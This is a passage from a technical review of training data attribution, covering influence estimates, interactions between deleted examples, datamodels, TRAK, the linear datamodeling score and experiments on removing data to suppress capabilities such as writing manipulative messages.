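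| Right end and its neighbour | 15 | +37 |

The effects of deleting each end on its own sum to 29, but deleting both raises the prediction by only 22, less than deleting the right end alone. Once the right end is gone, the low value at the left end tilts the line upwards to the right, and the prediction rises to 3. Deleting the left end as well removes the tilt and lowers the prediction to 0. The left end lowers the prediction in the full dataset but raises it in the dataset without the right end, so no single score for it can be correct in both.

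### Choosing documents from a ranking

A developer who ranks documents by score and deletes the top ones is using greedy selection. In the five-point example, the two end points have the highest single effects, so greedy selection deletes them, which raises the prediction by 22. Deleting the right end point and its neighbour would raise it by 37, the most of any pair. Greedy selection misses this pair because deleting the neighbour alone lowers the prediction, which puts it last in the ranking.

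Hu and colleagues prove that for any two examples with nonzero cross-leverage, there are training values for which greedy selection misses the best pair to delete, even when it uses exact single effects. Amplification can also make greedy selection fail. Suppose a dataset has two clusters, each with five identical copies. Deleting one example from cluster P changes a prediction by 3, and deleting one from cluster Q changes it by 1. Each example has leverage 0.02 in P and 0.18 in Q. Greedy selection deletes all of P, which changes the prediction by about 16. Deleting all of Q would have changed it by 41.

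These proofs show that greedy selection can fail, but not how often it does. They also concern particular predictions that Hu and colleagues chose to keep the algebra manageable, although the results hold for a range of nearby predictions.

An adaptive version of greedy selection deletes the top example, refits the model, recalculates the effect of every remaining example and repeats. In the five-point example, deleting the rightmost point changes its neighbour's effect from −9 to +12, so the adaptive version picks the neighbour next and finds the best pair. Hu and colleagues prove that it finds the best pair despite cancellation if the example with the largest single effect belongs to that pair. They also compared it with ordinary greedy selection on concrete-strength data, a waveform classification task and a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. The adaptive version found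 sets with larger average effects at every size they tried.

But it can't undo a choice, so with the two clusters it would start with P and miss Q. It also requires refitting the model after each deletion, which means thousands of training runs for a region of 10,000 documents.

### The most influential sets

For a regression with a single coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, avoid this step-by-step search. They start from an exact formula for how much the coefficient $\hat\beta$ changes when a set $S$ is deleted:

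$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{-S}=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}w_i}{T-\sum_{i\in S}c_i}$$

The score $w_i$ measures how strongly observation $i$ pulls on the coefficient, $c_i$ is its contribution to the curvature of the loss, and $T$ is the total curvature. The numerator and denominator are both simple sums, but their ratio is not, because each further deletion reduces the remaining curvature and so magnifies the effect of the earlier deletions.

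Konrad and Kuschnig describe three consequences.

- A set has joint influence if its effect is larger than the sum of its members' single effects.
- An observation is masked if it belongs to the most influential set of a given size but its single effect is too small to put it there.
- The most influential sets can be non-nested, meaning that the best set of one size is not contained in the best set of the next size up.

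They illustrate all three with five points. The best set of three to delete is the three leftmost points, which excludes the point with the largest single effect. Each of the three has a smaller effect alone, but deleting them together flattens the fitted line completely.

Ranking documents by their individual effects would leave masked documents out of the supporting region. The developer also can't safely extend a deletion by going further down the list, because the best 5,000 documents to delete may not all be among the best 10,000.

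Their search method starts with a guess, $\eta$, for the largest possible effect and ranks the observations by $w_i+\eta c_i$. It then calculates the exact effect of deleting the top $k$ and uses the result as the next guess. It repeats these steps until the set stops changing. If the first guess is zero, the first ranking is an ordinary ranking by score, and later rankings also account for the curvature that deleting each observation would remove. In simulations small enough to check every possible set, the method always found the best one. It chose 100,000 observations out of a million in under a fifth of a second.

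Konrad and Kuschnig then applied it to seven randomised trials of microcredit, where economists had estimated the average effect of access to small loans. Deleting one observation reversed the sign of the estimate in two trials, and deleting 15 was enough in all seven. The best set of a given size often did not contain the best smaller set. The adaptive greedy method usually came close to the largest possible effect, though often with a different set of observations. In a trial from Mongolia, it did much worse at moving the estimate in one direction, because an early choice led it away from the best sets and it fell further short as the sets got larger.

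There is a good argument for adding up scores when few documents are deleted. Konrad and Kuschnig show that if the number of deleted observations stays fixed while the dataset grows, the interactions disappear in the limit and a ranking by single scores becomes correct. A developer who deletes a handful of documents from a huge corpus may be close to that limit, but one who deletes a whole supporting region probably is not, because the region's share of the relevant text need not shrink as the corpus grows.

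### Interactions between pairs in a neural network

The exact formulas do not carry over to neural networks. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, therefore use an approximation. An ordinary influence estimate extrapolates in a straight line twice, from the deletion to the change in the weights and from the weights to the target $f$. They keep the straight line for the weights and allow the target to curve. For a training set of $N$ examples, the estimated effect of deleting $S$ becomes

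$$\frac1N\sum_{i\in S}\nabla f^{\top}u_i+\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}u_i^{\top}H_f\,u_j$$

The vector $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$ is the direction in which deleting example $i$ moves the weights, and $H_f$ is the curvature of the target. The left part is the usual sum of scores. The right part adds an interaction for every pair of examples, including each example paired with itself.

If the target is a loss that curves upwards in every direction, the interaction between two examples is positive when they move the weights in similar directions, close to zero when the directions are unrelated, and negative when they are opposite. Heo and colleagues work this out for a logistic regression classifier. Two similar inputs with the same label, such as two pushy sales letters both marked manipulative, have a positive interaction. If one of the letters is marked honest, the interaction is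 negative. Inputs with little in common have an interaction near zero, whatever their labels.

They checked the estimates by retraining on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, small networks on pictures of clothing, concrete strength and measurements of Parkinson's patients, and a larger network, ResNet-9, on photographs. For each combination, they built 50 groups of similar examples. Each group contained a random training example and the 399 others whose model outputs were closest to that example's, or 99 others for the small concrete dataset. They retrained from scratch without each group and compared the change in average test loss with the predicted change.

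Ordinary summed influence ranked the groups well on handwritten digits, but its correlation with retraining was near zero on the harder combinations. The estimate with interactions had the highest correlation on all six combinations, up to 0.67 above summed influence. TRAK and TracIn, two other attribution methods that sum individual scores, did about as well as summed influence. An older correction, which allows the weights to curve instead of the target, was unstable.

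This test is harder than those with random groups, but it measures only the order of the groups, so it can't show whether the predicted effects were the right size. *Datamodels and benchmarks built on random subsets* discusses the tests with random groups and Hu and colleagues' criticism of an additive benchmark.

The choice of target may help explain why summed influence did so badly. Hu and colleagues point out that if the target is the training loss, every example gets a score of zero, because the gradient of that loss is zero at the trained weights. The summed scores then predict that deleting any region leaves the training loss unchanged, although the actual loss can only stay the same or rise. Average test loss is a similar quantity, and its gradient may also be small at the trained weights. A developer who uses a broad average to check for general damage could therefore get a reassuring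 prediction from summed scores for any region.

### Removing data and adding data

Tailor and colleagues criticize summed scores for counting near-duplicates several times over, whereas amplification makes the sum too small. These points are compatible because one applies when the developer is adding data and the other when the developer is removing it.

In the toy case where either region is enough, adding A alone to an empty corpus gains 100 points, and so does adding B alone. Summing these effects predicts a gain of 200 from adding both, but the true gain is 100. Removing either region alone from the full corpus loses nothing, so the sum predicts no loss from removing both, when the true loss is 100. Redundancy therefore makes the sum too large for adding data and too small for removing it. When the model needs both regions, the sum is too small for adding data and too large for removing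 it.

In Heo and colleagues' formula, adding a group instead of deleting it also reverses the sign of the summed scores but leaves the interactions unchanged. If the examples are helpful and similar, the interactions reduce the benefit of adding them and increase the harm of removing them.

The evidence from language models concerns adding data. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, on 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, chosen separately for each of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest ordinary influence gave an average score of 57.3, worse than the 63.0 from random examples. Choosing them one at a time, with a penalty for interacting with those already chosen, gave 66.9. The penalty was the only difference between the two influence-based methods. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the examples chosen by ordinary influence came mostly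 from a few of the ten digits. These results show that redundancy can make an influence ranking a poor way to select data, but they don't measure the error in predicting the effect of a deletion.

Tailor and colleagues encountered the same difference in their own method. They first defined a group's score as the increase in uncertainty about a prediction when the model trains without that group. This measure lacks diminishing returns (it is not submodular), so a greedy search is not guaranteed to find a group that scores close to the best. They replaced it with the reduction in uncertainty from training on the group alone, which they describe as submodular, and for which greedy search achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. The two measures approximately agree when the data are very noisy. In other cases they can differ, and a developer planning a removal needs the original measure,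 because the replacement measures the effect of adding data to an empty corpus.

### Why the errors favour removal

Heo and colleagues' formula implies that if the target is a loss and curves upwards, the interactions for a whole group can never sum to less than zero. Deleting helpful data therefore raises the loss by more than the summed scores predict, and deleting harmful data lowers it by less, so the summed scores make both kinds of removal look better than they are.

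The asymmetry depends on positive curvature. When a model needs both regions in the toy example, the sum overstates the harm because the test score can't fall below zero. A loss that curves downwards can have the same effect, and Heo and colleagues allow for this possibility in neural networks.

The effect of removing many documents together also depends on how far the weights move. Heo and colleagues estimate that movement in a straight line, so their formula leaves out the amplification that Hu and colleagues found. Amplification adds to the harm of removing helpful data, but it can also increase the benefit of removing harmful data, which counteracts the effect of the curvature.

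Suppose a deletion moves the weights in a single direction. Summed scores predict that the loss will rise or fall by 10, and curvature adds 1 if the weights move as far as estimated. If they move twice as far, the predicted change doubles to 20 and the contribution from curvature quadruples to 4.

| Actual movement of the weights | Deleting helpful data (sum predicts +10) | Deleting harmful data (sum predicts −10) |
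|---|---|---|
| As estimated | +11 | −9 |
| 2 times the estimate | +24 | −16 |
| 10 times the estimate | +200 | 0 |

For helpful data, the sum is too small in every row. For harmful data, it overstates the benefit in the first and last rows and understates it in the middle one. The last row corresponds to deleting 90% of the text that determines a weight. Heo and colleagues would calculate an interaction term 100 times too small in that row, because the term depends on the square of a movement that they underestimate tenfold.

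Koh and colleagues found that influence usually underestimates the effects of deletions, except for those predicted to lower the loss on a test example. For these deletions, amplification and curvature work in opposite directions, so influence should not consistently underestimate or overestimate the effects. This could explain the exception, but their experiments did not separate the two causes, so the explanation is untested.

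The claim about harm is therefore the more reliable half of the asymmetry, but it can also fail if the deleted documents move the weights in different directions. Their effects can then cancel, making the joint harm smaller than the sum of the individual harms. Attribution selected the documents in a supporting region for the same behaviour, so amplification seems more likely for that behaviour. For other capabilities, the documents may have much less in common.

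This matters when a developer weighs predicted losses against predicted gains. Suppose summed scores predict that deleting the region will make the model slightly worse at spotting scams and improve its polite replies by the same amount. The predicted loss is probably too small, and the predicted gain could be wrong in either direction, so the developer cannot assume the trade is even.

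## Datamodels and benchmarks built on random subsets

Researchers fit datamodels to retrained models, but they retrain those models on random subsets of the data, not on a corpus that lacks one whole region.

### How researchers make a datamodel

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the method with image classifiers. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. To make a datamodel for one test photograph, they follow these steps:

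1. Draw a random half of the training photographs.
2. Train a model from scratch on that half.
3. Record the model's margin on the test photograph, which is how far its score for the correct label exceeds its highest score for a wrong one.
4. Repeat many times with new random halves.
5. Fit a linear function that predicts the margin from the list of photographs in each half.

If $f_j$ is the margin of the model trained on subset $S_j$, the last step chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

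$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(w_0+\sum_{i\in S_j}w_i-f_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of photograph $i$, an estimate of how much the margin rises when that photograph is in the training set. The fit includes a penalty $\lambda$ that pushes most weights to zero, because a prediction probably depends on only a few of the 50,000 photographs. A fit to 10,000 models with the penalty predicted the results for new subsets more accurately than a fit to 300,000 models without it.

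Ilyas and colleagues could train 300,000 models because each took 17 seconds on one processor and they could reuse the same models for every test photograph. For new random halves, the predicted margins correlated with the actual ones at more than 0.99. Training a deep network is complicated, so it is surprising that a plain sum predicts its outcome this well. The result is good evidence for additive estimates, at least when the data left out are random.

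### TRAK

Nobody can train a large language model 300,000 times. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate a datamodel with far fewer trained models. Their method, also called TRAK, replaces the network with a linear model whose inputs are gradients of the network's output. Each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights, so TRAK compresses it by random projection to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Attribution then reduces to a problem in logistic regression, and the score of training example $i$ for a target $z$ is

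$$\tau_i(z)=\phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here $\phi(z)$ and $\phi_i$ are the compressed gradients of the target and the training example, $\Phi$ is the matrix of all the training examples' compressed gradients, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer for example $i$. The formula closely resembles an influence function, since both place an inverse curvature term between two gradients. TRAK averages the formula's terms over several models trained on random subsets and sets small scores to zero.

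In tests on image and language classifiers, TRAK predicted about as well as datamodels with, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that TRAK introduces substantial error by replacing the network with a linear model, but that its scores still separate highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy that separation. The paper's proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples. These results support using TRAK to find candidates for removal more than to predict the effect of removing them.

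The logistic regression formula that TRAK adapts divides each score by one minus the example's leverage, as Rubinstein and Hopkins's correction does. Park and colleagues dropped this step because it hardly changed their estimates. Dropping it is reasonable for single examples in a large dataset, but a group's joint leverage can still be large.

### The linear datamodeling score

To compare attribution methods, Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS). It measures how well a method's scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets. The researcher draws $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, each containing the same share $\alpha$ of the training data, and trains a model on each. For each subset, the researcher adds up the scores of the examples it contains. The LDS is the rank correlation, $\rho$, between these sums and the models' actual outputs:

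$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,z)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(z;\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(z)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

In this formula, $f(z;\theta(S_j))$ is the output for target $z$ of the model trained on $S_j$.

Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data, for a total of 500 training runs. They averaged the outputs of the five models to reduce the effect of the seed, and averaged the LDS over 2,000 test examples. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used 50 random halves and reports an LDS for TRAK of 0.32 on a small image classifier, 0.46 on a model that composes music and 0.17 on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Because only one model was trained per half, some of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 is probably seed noise that no method could predict. Still, 0.17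 is a weak correlation, even though random subsets are the easy case.

### What random halves contain

Suppose the developer in the running example computes an LDS for manipulative messages, using 100 random halves of the 10 million documents. On average, a half keeps 5,000 of the 10,000 documents in the supporting region, with a standard deviation of 50. The most extreme of the 100 halves would probably keep about 4,875 or 5,125. The planned removal keeps none, which is 100 standard deviations below the average. The probability that a random half omits the whole region has about 3,000 zeros after the decimal point.

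Changing the size of the subsets doesn't help. Deleting a random 1% of the corpus removes about 100 of the region's 10,000 documents, give or take 10, and the developer wants to remove them all. A random 10% of the corpus keeps only about 1,000 of them, but it also drops 90% of the other text. In all these subsets, the region still makes up about 0.1% of the text. A high LDS therefore shows that a method predicts well when the corpus shrinks and its mixture stays nearly the same, but the developer intends to change the mixture by removing the whole region.

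How much this matters depends on how the score changes with the number of documents. Suppose the model's score on a fraud-detection test is $100k/(k+500)$, where $k$ is the number of documents from the region in its training data. The first few hundred documents raise the score the most, and later ones add little. A datamodel fitted to random halves of the training data would estimate the slope of this curve near $k=5{,}000$.

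| Documents from the region | Actual score | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| 5,050 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| 5,000 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 4,950 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 82.6 |

For any half of the training data that the developer is likely to draw, the datamodel's prediction is correct to within about 0.02 points. It also ranks these halves perfectly, so the LDS would be 1 if nothing else affected the score. Yet the datamodel predicts that deleting the region will lower the score by 16.5 points, when the actual drop is 95.2.

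Random subsets can test the removal of a fact that appears in only a handful of documents. If five documents support a behaviour, about one in 32 random halves of the training data omits all five, so 100 halves would include about three complete removals. A broad social behaviour draws on so many documents that a random half is very unlikely to omit them all.

### Other things the score does not measure

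The LDS is a rank correlation, so it does not depend on the size of the predicted effects. If a method's scores are all ten times too small, its LDS is the same as if they were correct. A developer who will accept a loss of at most two points in fraud-spotting therefore cannot use an LDS to check whether a removal stays within that limit. The rankings in Koh and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation.

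The LDS also assumes that effects are additive, because it sums a method's scores to make predictions. Park and colleagues justify this by saying that most attribution methods are additive anyway, either by definition or because they use a first-order approximation. Hu and colleagues, who proved how far the sum of individual effects can be from the combined effect, question the use of additive metrics such as the LDS. A method that estimates interactions, like Heo and colleagues', has to discard them to produce the one number per document that the LDS requires. Researchers could fix this by letting each method predict a subset's output in its own way, but a method that models interactions would still have little chance to do better. A random half contains about half of every large cluster of near-copies, so the interactions would vary little from one subset to the next.

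Finally, each LDS concerns a single output. An average over 2,000 test examples combines 2,000 separate comparisons, each between one output and the scores computed for it. A method could have an excellent LDS for both manipulative messages and spotting fraud, and the developer still wouldn't know how much removing the documents that support manipulation would harm the model's ability to spot fraud.

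Zhang and colleagues also object that the LDS evaluates scores against a class of models trained in the same way, not against one particular trained model. This objection matters less for removing data than for explaining an existing model's output, since a developer who removes data is going to train a new model anyway.

### The case for random subsets

Random subsets are chosen without using any attribution method, so they don't favour one, and every method has to predict the same outcomes. Researchers can also share the models trained on these subsets. Zhang and colleagues took their 50 retrained models from a public library, whereas a test that deletes each method's top-ranked documents needs new training runs for every method and every target. Still, *DATE-LM* describes the LDS as infeasible for larger language models because it takes hundreds of training runs.

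A method with a low LDS poorly predicts the effects of removing random parts of the corpus, so there is little reason to trust its predictions for a targeted removal.

The best argument for datamodels is that their predictions can hold for training sets very unlike the random subsets they were fitted to. Ilyas and colleagues deleted between 10 and 1,280 training photographs chosen for their relevance to a particular test photograph. They used five selection methods, including the highest datamodel weights, the lowest weights and the highest influence scores. By the same calculation as before, deleting all 1,280 chosen photographs is about 36 standard deviations from the average number of them that a random half of CIFAR-10 leaves out. The datamodels weren't guaranteed to work that far out, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a dataset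 of satellite images.

So the number of standard deviations does not by itself show that a prediction will fail. A datamodel extrapolates well if the response is close to a straight line between the random subsets and the targeted removal, and for these photographs it apparently was. There are reasons to doubt that the same would hold for the 10,000 documents:

- The largest deletion took 2.6% of CIFAR-10. Each class has 5,000 training photographs, so even if all 1,280 came from the target's own class, about three quarters of that class remained. The developer may be deleting 90% or more of the text on a subject.
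- The correlation pools deletions that differ 128-fold in size, and it pools helpful photographs with harmful ones. Such large differences are easier to rank than small ones.
- Datamodels fitted to subsets of different sizes behaved differently, and each was better at predicting some kinds of deletion than others. If the response were exactly linear, they would all estimate the same weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that part of the error may come from a response that isn't linear and part from training too few models.

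### Tests that delete the top-ranked data

Some tests delete the data that a method ranks highest and then retrain. In the brittleness test, researchers take a test example that the model classifies correctly and look for the smallest set of training examples whose deletion makes retrained models get it wrong. Ilyas and colleagues ran the test on 300 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each one, they deleted the training photographs with the highest datamodel weights, retrained, and adjusted how many they deleted until the prediction flipped. Deleting 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training photographs was enough for about half of the test photographs, and deleting fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. With the best rival method, flipping the predictions for a fifth required deleting over 600. In over 90% of cases, further retraining confirmed that the deletion caused the error.

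This is direct evidence that attribution can find data that a prediction depends on. But a flip only shows that the margin fell below zero. The test doesn't measure whether the method predicted how far the margin fell, or whether the deletion also flipped the predictions for other photographs.

DATE-LM applied a similar test to facts in language models. It fine-tuned three models on 5,473 short factual statements. About 2,500 of these concerned 20 chosen entities, and in half of those the researchers had consistently replaced the right answer with a wrong one. For example, they replaced Italy with Canada, so one statement gave Canada as the origin of an Italian cheese. They then collected held-out questions to which the model gave the planted wrong answer in all five attempts. For each entity, they deleted the ten training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained, and counted how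 often the new model still gave the planted answers.

| Method used to choose the deletions | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS, a refinement of gradient similarity | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 15.5% | 14.8% | too costly |
| Representation matching | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
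| Keyword search (BM25) | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |

The rate started at 100% because the researchers had selected questions that the original model always got wrong in this way. Every method seems to have sharply reduced it. The fall to 1% for gradient similarity on the largest model is the most impressive, and the gap between it and the other methods on that model is hard to dismiss.

However, the test gives no results for a model retrained on all the data, or for one retrained without ten random examples per entity. Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Half of the statements about each entity were true and half were false, so the answer to a new question may well have depended on the random seed. Across all the held-out questions, Pythia-1B gave the planted answer only 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 44%. The test used questions that the model from one training run consistently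 got wrong, and a model from another run would not get them all wrong. There were also about 60 planted falsehoods per entity on average, so deleting ten left most of them in place. Either those ten mattered far more than the other 50, or retraining itself accounts for much of the change. The reported averages don't settle this, because they cover five sets of answers from a retrained model, not five retrainings.

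DATE-LM's safety experiment has a similar problem. The researchers mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones, deleted the 30 examples that a method ranked as most unsafe, and retrained. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that a judge model gave the worst safety rating, for three sources of unsafe examples.

| Fine-tuning data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
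|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and unsafe | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Without 30 examples chosen by LESS | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Without 30 chosen by representation matching | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Harmless only | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS reduced the rate in every column. On ToxicChat, though, deleting 30 of the 97 unsafe examples appears to have made the model safer than leaving out all 97. On JailbreakBench, representation matching identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly, yet deleting 30 of them apparently raised the rate by 14 points. This is most likely because results differ by ten points or more between training runs, in which case several of the improvements are too small to interpret. *Retraining as the test: randomness, model size and controls* covers how many runs such a comparison needs.

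### Scores from an untrained model

Zhang and colleagues ran the brittleness test on a small network that classifies pictures of handwritten digits or clothing, using 500 training images and 100 test images. They computed attribution scores with four methods, once from the trained network and once from an untrained network with random initial weights. Deleting the top-ranked images flipped more predictions than deleting random ones, even when the scores came from the untrained network.

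The result was similar for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. TRAK scores computed before the fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.18, slightly above the 0.16 of scores computed after it. The difference is too small to mean much, but one would expect the later scores to predict the articles' effects better, because the model had learned from the articles by then.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an untrained model's gradients already point in directions that reduce the loss. For the small network, scores from the untrained model probably mostly measure how closely images resemble each other. The gradient for an image depends on its pixels and its label, so two similar images of the same digit have similar gradients even when the weights are random. Removing the training images that most resemble a test image makes the trained network more likely to misclassify it.

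Zhang and colleagues see a practical benefit, since developers could filter data without first training a model. But the result weakens the case for using such scores to justify a removal. If scores from an untrained network can beat random deletion, then beating random deletion doesn't show that scores describe what a trained network learned. It shows that they find relevant examples, which a search for similar text might also do. Random deletion is also a weak baseline. Twenty images taken at random from 500 digits would include only about two of any particular digit, so removing them would hardly affect the model.

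Comparing datamodels with other ways of finding relevant data is much more demanding. Ilyas and colleagues did this in their brittleness test, where one of the other methods chose the training photographs that a trained network represents most similarly to the target. Datamodels needed far fewer deletions than any other method, so resemblance alone can't explain their success.

### What a benchmark of targeted removal would contain

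A benchmark for whether data is safe to remove would test the deletion of whole regions of the training data. Before any retraining, each method would have to predict how many points each deletion would change the target behaviour and a list of other capabilities. The benchmark would grade the size of the errors as well as the ranking.

Deleting each region in stages, such as 25%, 50%, 90% and 100%, would reveal a bend like the one in the fraud-spotting example. The staged deletions also need controls. Retraining on the full corpus with new seeds would show how much results vary without any deletions. Deleting the same number of random documents would show the effect of having less data, and deleting documents found by keyword search would show whether attribution works any better than choosing documents by resemblance.

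Testing each attribution method on the region it selects would require separate retrained models for each method. The organizers could avoid most of this retraining by choosing the regions themselves, such as all the scam reports or all the text from one forum. Every method would then predict the effects of the same deletions, and everyone could reuse the same models, as they do for the LDS. Ten regions, four stages and three seeds would require 120 training runs. Adding 30 runs for random deletions and ten for the full corpus would bring the total to 160, fewer than the 500 that Park and colleagues used for 100 random halves. Each run would still take a lot of compute for a large language model, and this design would test only how well a method predicts the effects of a removal. To test how well it selects the documents, the organizers would have to delete some regions that the methods chose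 and compare the results with deletions chosen by keyword search.

The organizers would also have to decide which other capabilities go on the list. A method's developers shouldn't decide this, because they could leave out the ones their removals damage.

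## Side effects on capabilities that were not scored

One can picture a table with a row for every document in the corpus and a column for every behaviour of the model. Attribution scores for one target fill in a single column. For the developer with the manipulative model, a corner of that table might look like this, with invented scores:

| Document | Writing manipulative messages | Spotting fraud | Turning down an offer politely |
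|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy sales letter | 9 | ? | ? |
| Scam report | 9 | ? | ? |
| Forum thread on refusing an offer | 6 | ? | ? |
| Cake recipe | 0 | ? | ? |

Deleting a document from the training data removes its contribution to every capability, including those that were not scored. Attribution scores for one capability, even if perfectly accurate, don't measure the document's effect on the others.

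This is because an influence score multiplies the gradient of the target by the direction in which a document moves the weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, and manipulation depends on the first and fraud-spotting on the second. Deleting the scam report changes the weights by −3 and −5, and deleting the sales letter changes them by −3 and +5. Both deletions reduce manipulation equally, but one makes the model worse at spotting fraud and the other makes it better. In a real model the two behaviours would share many weights, so their columns might well be correlated, but the developer would have to compute the second column to find out.

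Computing more columns is worthwhile for any capability that seems to be at risk, but there is no natural last column.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated many effects of each training example on one kind of behaviour, refusing a request. They fitted a simple formula that uses 75 features of a small Llama model's internal activity to predict whether the model will refuse. Many of the features respond to a recognisable kind of request, such as violent scenes or trivia questions, and each has a coefficient for how strongly it counts towards refusal. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they estimated how a single training step would change the 75 coefficients.

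One example paired a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. Compared with the other examples, its most unusual effect was on the feature for violent scenes, as one would hope. But it also pushed the features for describing religious and ethnic groups and for harmless trivia towards refusal, and a feature for copyright permissions towards compliance. Scoring only violent requests would not have shown these other changes.

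These are changes in a formula, not in measured behaviour. The formula classified 64–70% of requests correctly, while always guessing the more common answer would have scored 50–68%. The calculation also covers one step of adding an example, not retraining without it. Habibi and colleagues did retrain after reviewers removed examples that mainly affected the wrong features, and accuracy on 200 test requests rose from 79.5% to 84%. However, they trained each model only once and did not test removing random examples instead, so the choice of examples may not explain the gain.

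### Documents that teach several things

Deleting documents to remove one capability can damage another, most simply when the same documents teach both. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from language models while keeping biology, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge that is closely related to useful knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and used a classifier rather than an attribution method to choose what to remove.

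They compared two kinds of filtering. Document filtering drops every page the classifier labels medical. Token filtering acts on individual tokens, the words and word fragments a model reads, and has two versions. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

The document classifier labelled 18% of the pages medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical, so document filtering also discarded a similar amount of non-medical text. It still left a lot of medical text behind, since 77% of all pages contained at least one medical token. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of document and token filtering, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained models with 521 million weights on the rest. When the two methods made models equally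 worse at predicting medical text, token filtering did less damage to their prediction of biology text.

The advantage of token filtering over document filtering grew with model size. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures measure how much medical ability the models lost, not the side effects on other subjects. Rathi and Radford argue that a large enough model can learn the wanted subjects from whatever text the filter leaves, but their stricter filters made models worse in all areas.

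Masking seems well suited to the developer's scam reports, because the model could read a swindler's quoted message without learning to write it, and still learn to write the explanation that follows. Rathi and Radford warn that masking may let a model form some internal representation of the masked text. That is a drawback when the aim is to remove medical knowledge, but it could help a model recognise fraud without committing it. Their experiments do not test this for any social capability, and masking would require the developer to label the manipulative sentences in 10,000 documents instead of deleting the documents whole.

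### A change in the balance of evidence

Deleting data can also affect a capability by changing which of two competing patterns is more common in the remaining text. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied such a competition in a language model with only 11.5 million weights. The model had to continue sentences like "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". "She" is correct because Sue is a girl's name, but "he" is more common in the corpus.

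When trained on web text, the model first learned the rule. After 925 of 4,400 training steps, it chose correctly in 94% of test sentences with a girl's name. By step 3,500, its accuracy on the same sentences was close to zero, although nobody had removed any evidence for the rule from the training data. The model still answered correctly when the name was a boy's, because the rule then called for the more common word. The overall training loss did not reflect the change.

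According to Li and Sreedhar, whether a rule survives depends on its support frequency, which is how often the training text contains examples of it. For the pronoun rule, they counted how often "she" appeared within 16 tokens of a feminine cue. The rule survived in all nine runs on a corpus of simple children's stories, where this pairing is common, and in none of the nine runs on web text, where it is rare. The amount of unique training data affected how far the rule declined on web text, but never whether it survived.

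Stories and web pages differ in many other ways, so the researchers also edited the evidence inside the story corpus by replacing correct pronouns after girls' names with wrong ones. When they replaced every such pronoun, the rule disappeared in all three runs. When they replaced 43.7% of them, which made supporting and contrary evidence about equal, no run met their criterion for having lost the rule.

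The researchers repeated the experiment with a second rule, the use of "an" before a vowel. Accuracy fell as they changed more instances of "an" to "a", from 96% with no changes to 0% when they had changed them all. This edit had few visible side effects, since scores on pronouns, negation and irregular verbs stayed within five points of the originals throughout. In the pronoun experiment, changing 64.5% of pronouns also made two of the three models lose the unrelated "a" and "an" rule. Changing every pronoun did not cause enough of this damage to fail the same check, so the loss at 64.5% may be ordinary variation between runs.

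Li and Sreedhar conclude that data filtering could keep a model from learning a rare rule by reducing the number of examples that support it. This is an inference, because none of their experiments deleted supporting examples. Each edit instead turned a supporting example into a contrary one, which changes the balance much faster than deletion does. The story corpus had 485,862 instances of "an" before a vowel and 20,731 of "a" before a vowel, a ratio of 23 to 1. Changing half of the correct instances brought the ratio down to 0.92 to 1, and accuracy fell to 67%. Deleting half of them would have left a ratio of almost 12 to 1. Reaching 0.92 to 1 by deletion alone would require deleting 96% of the correct instances.

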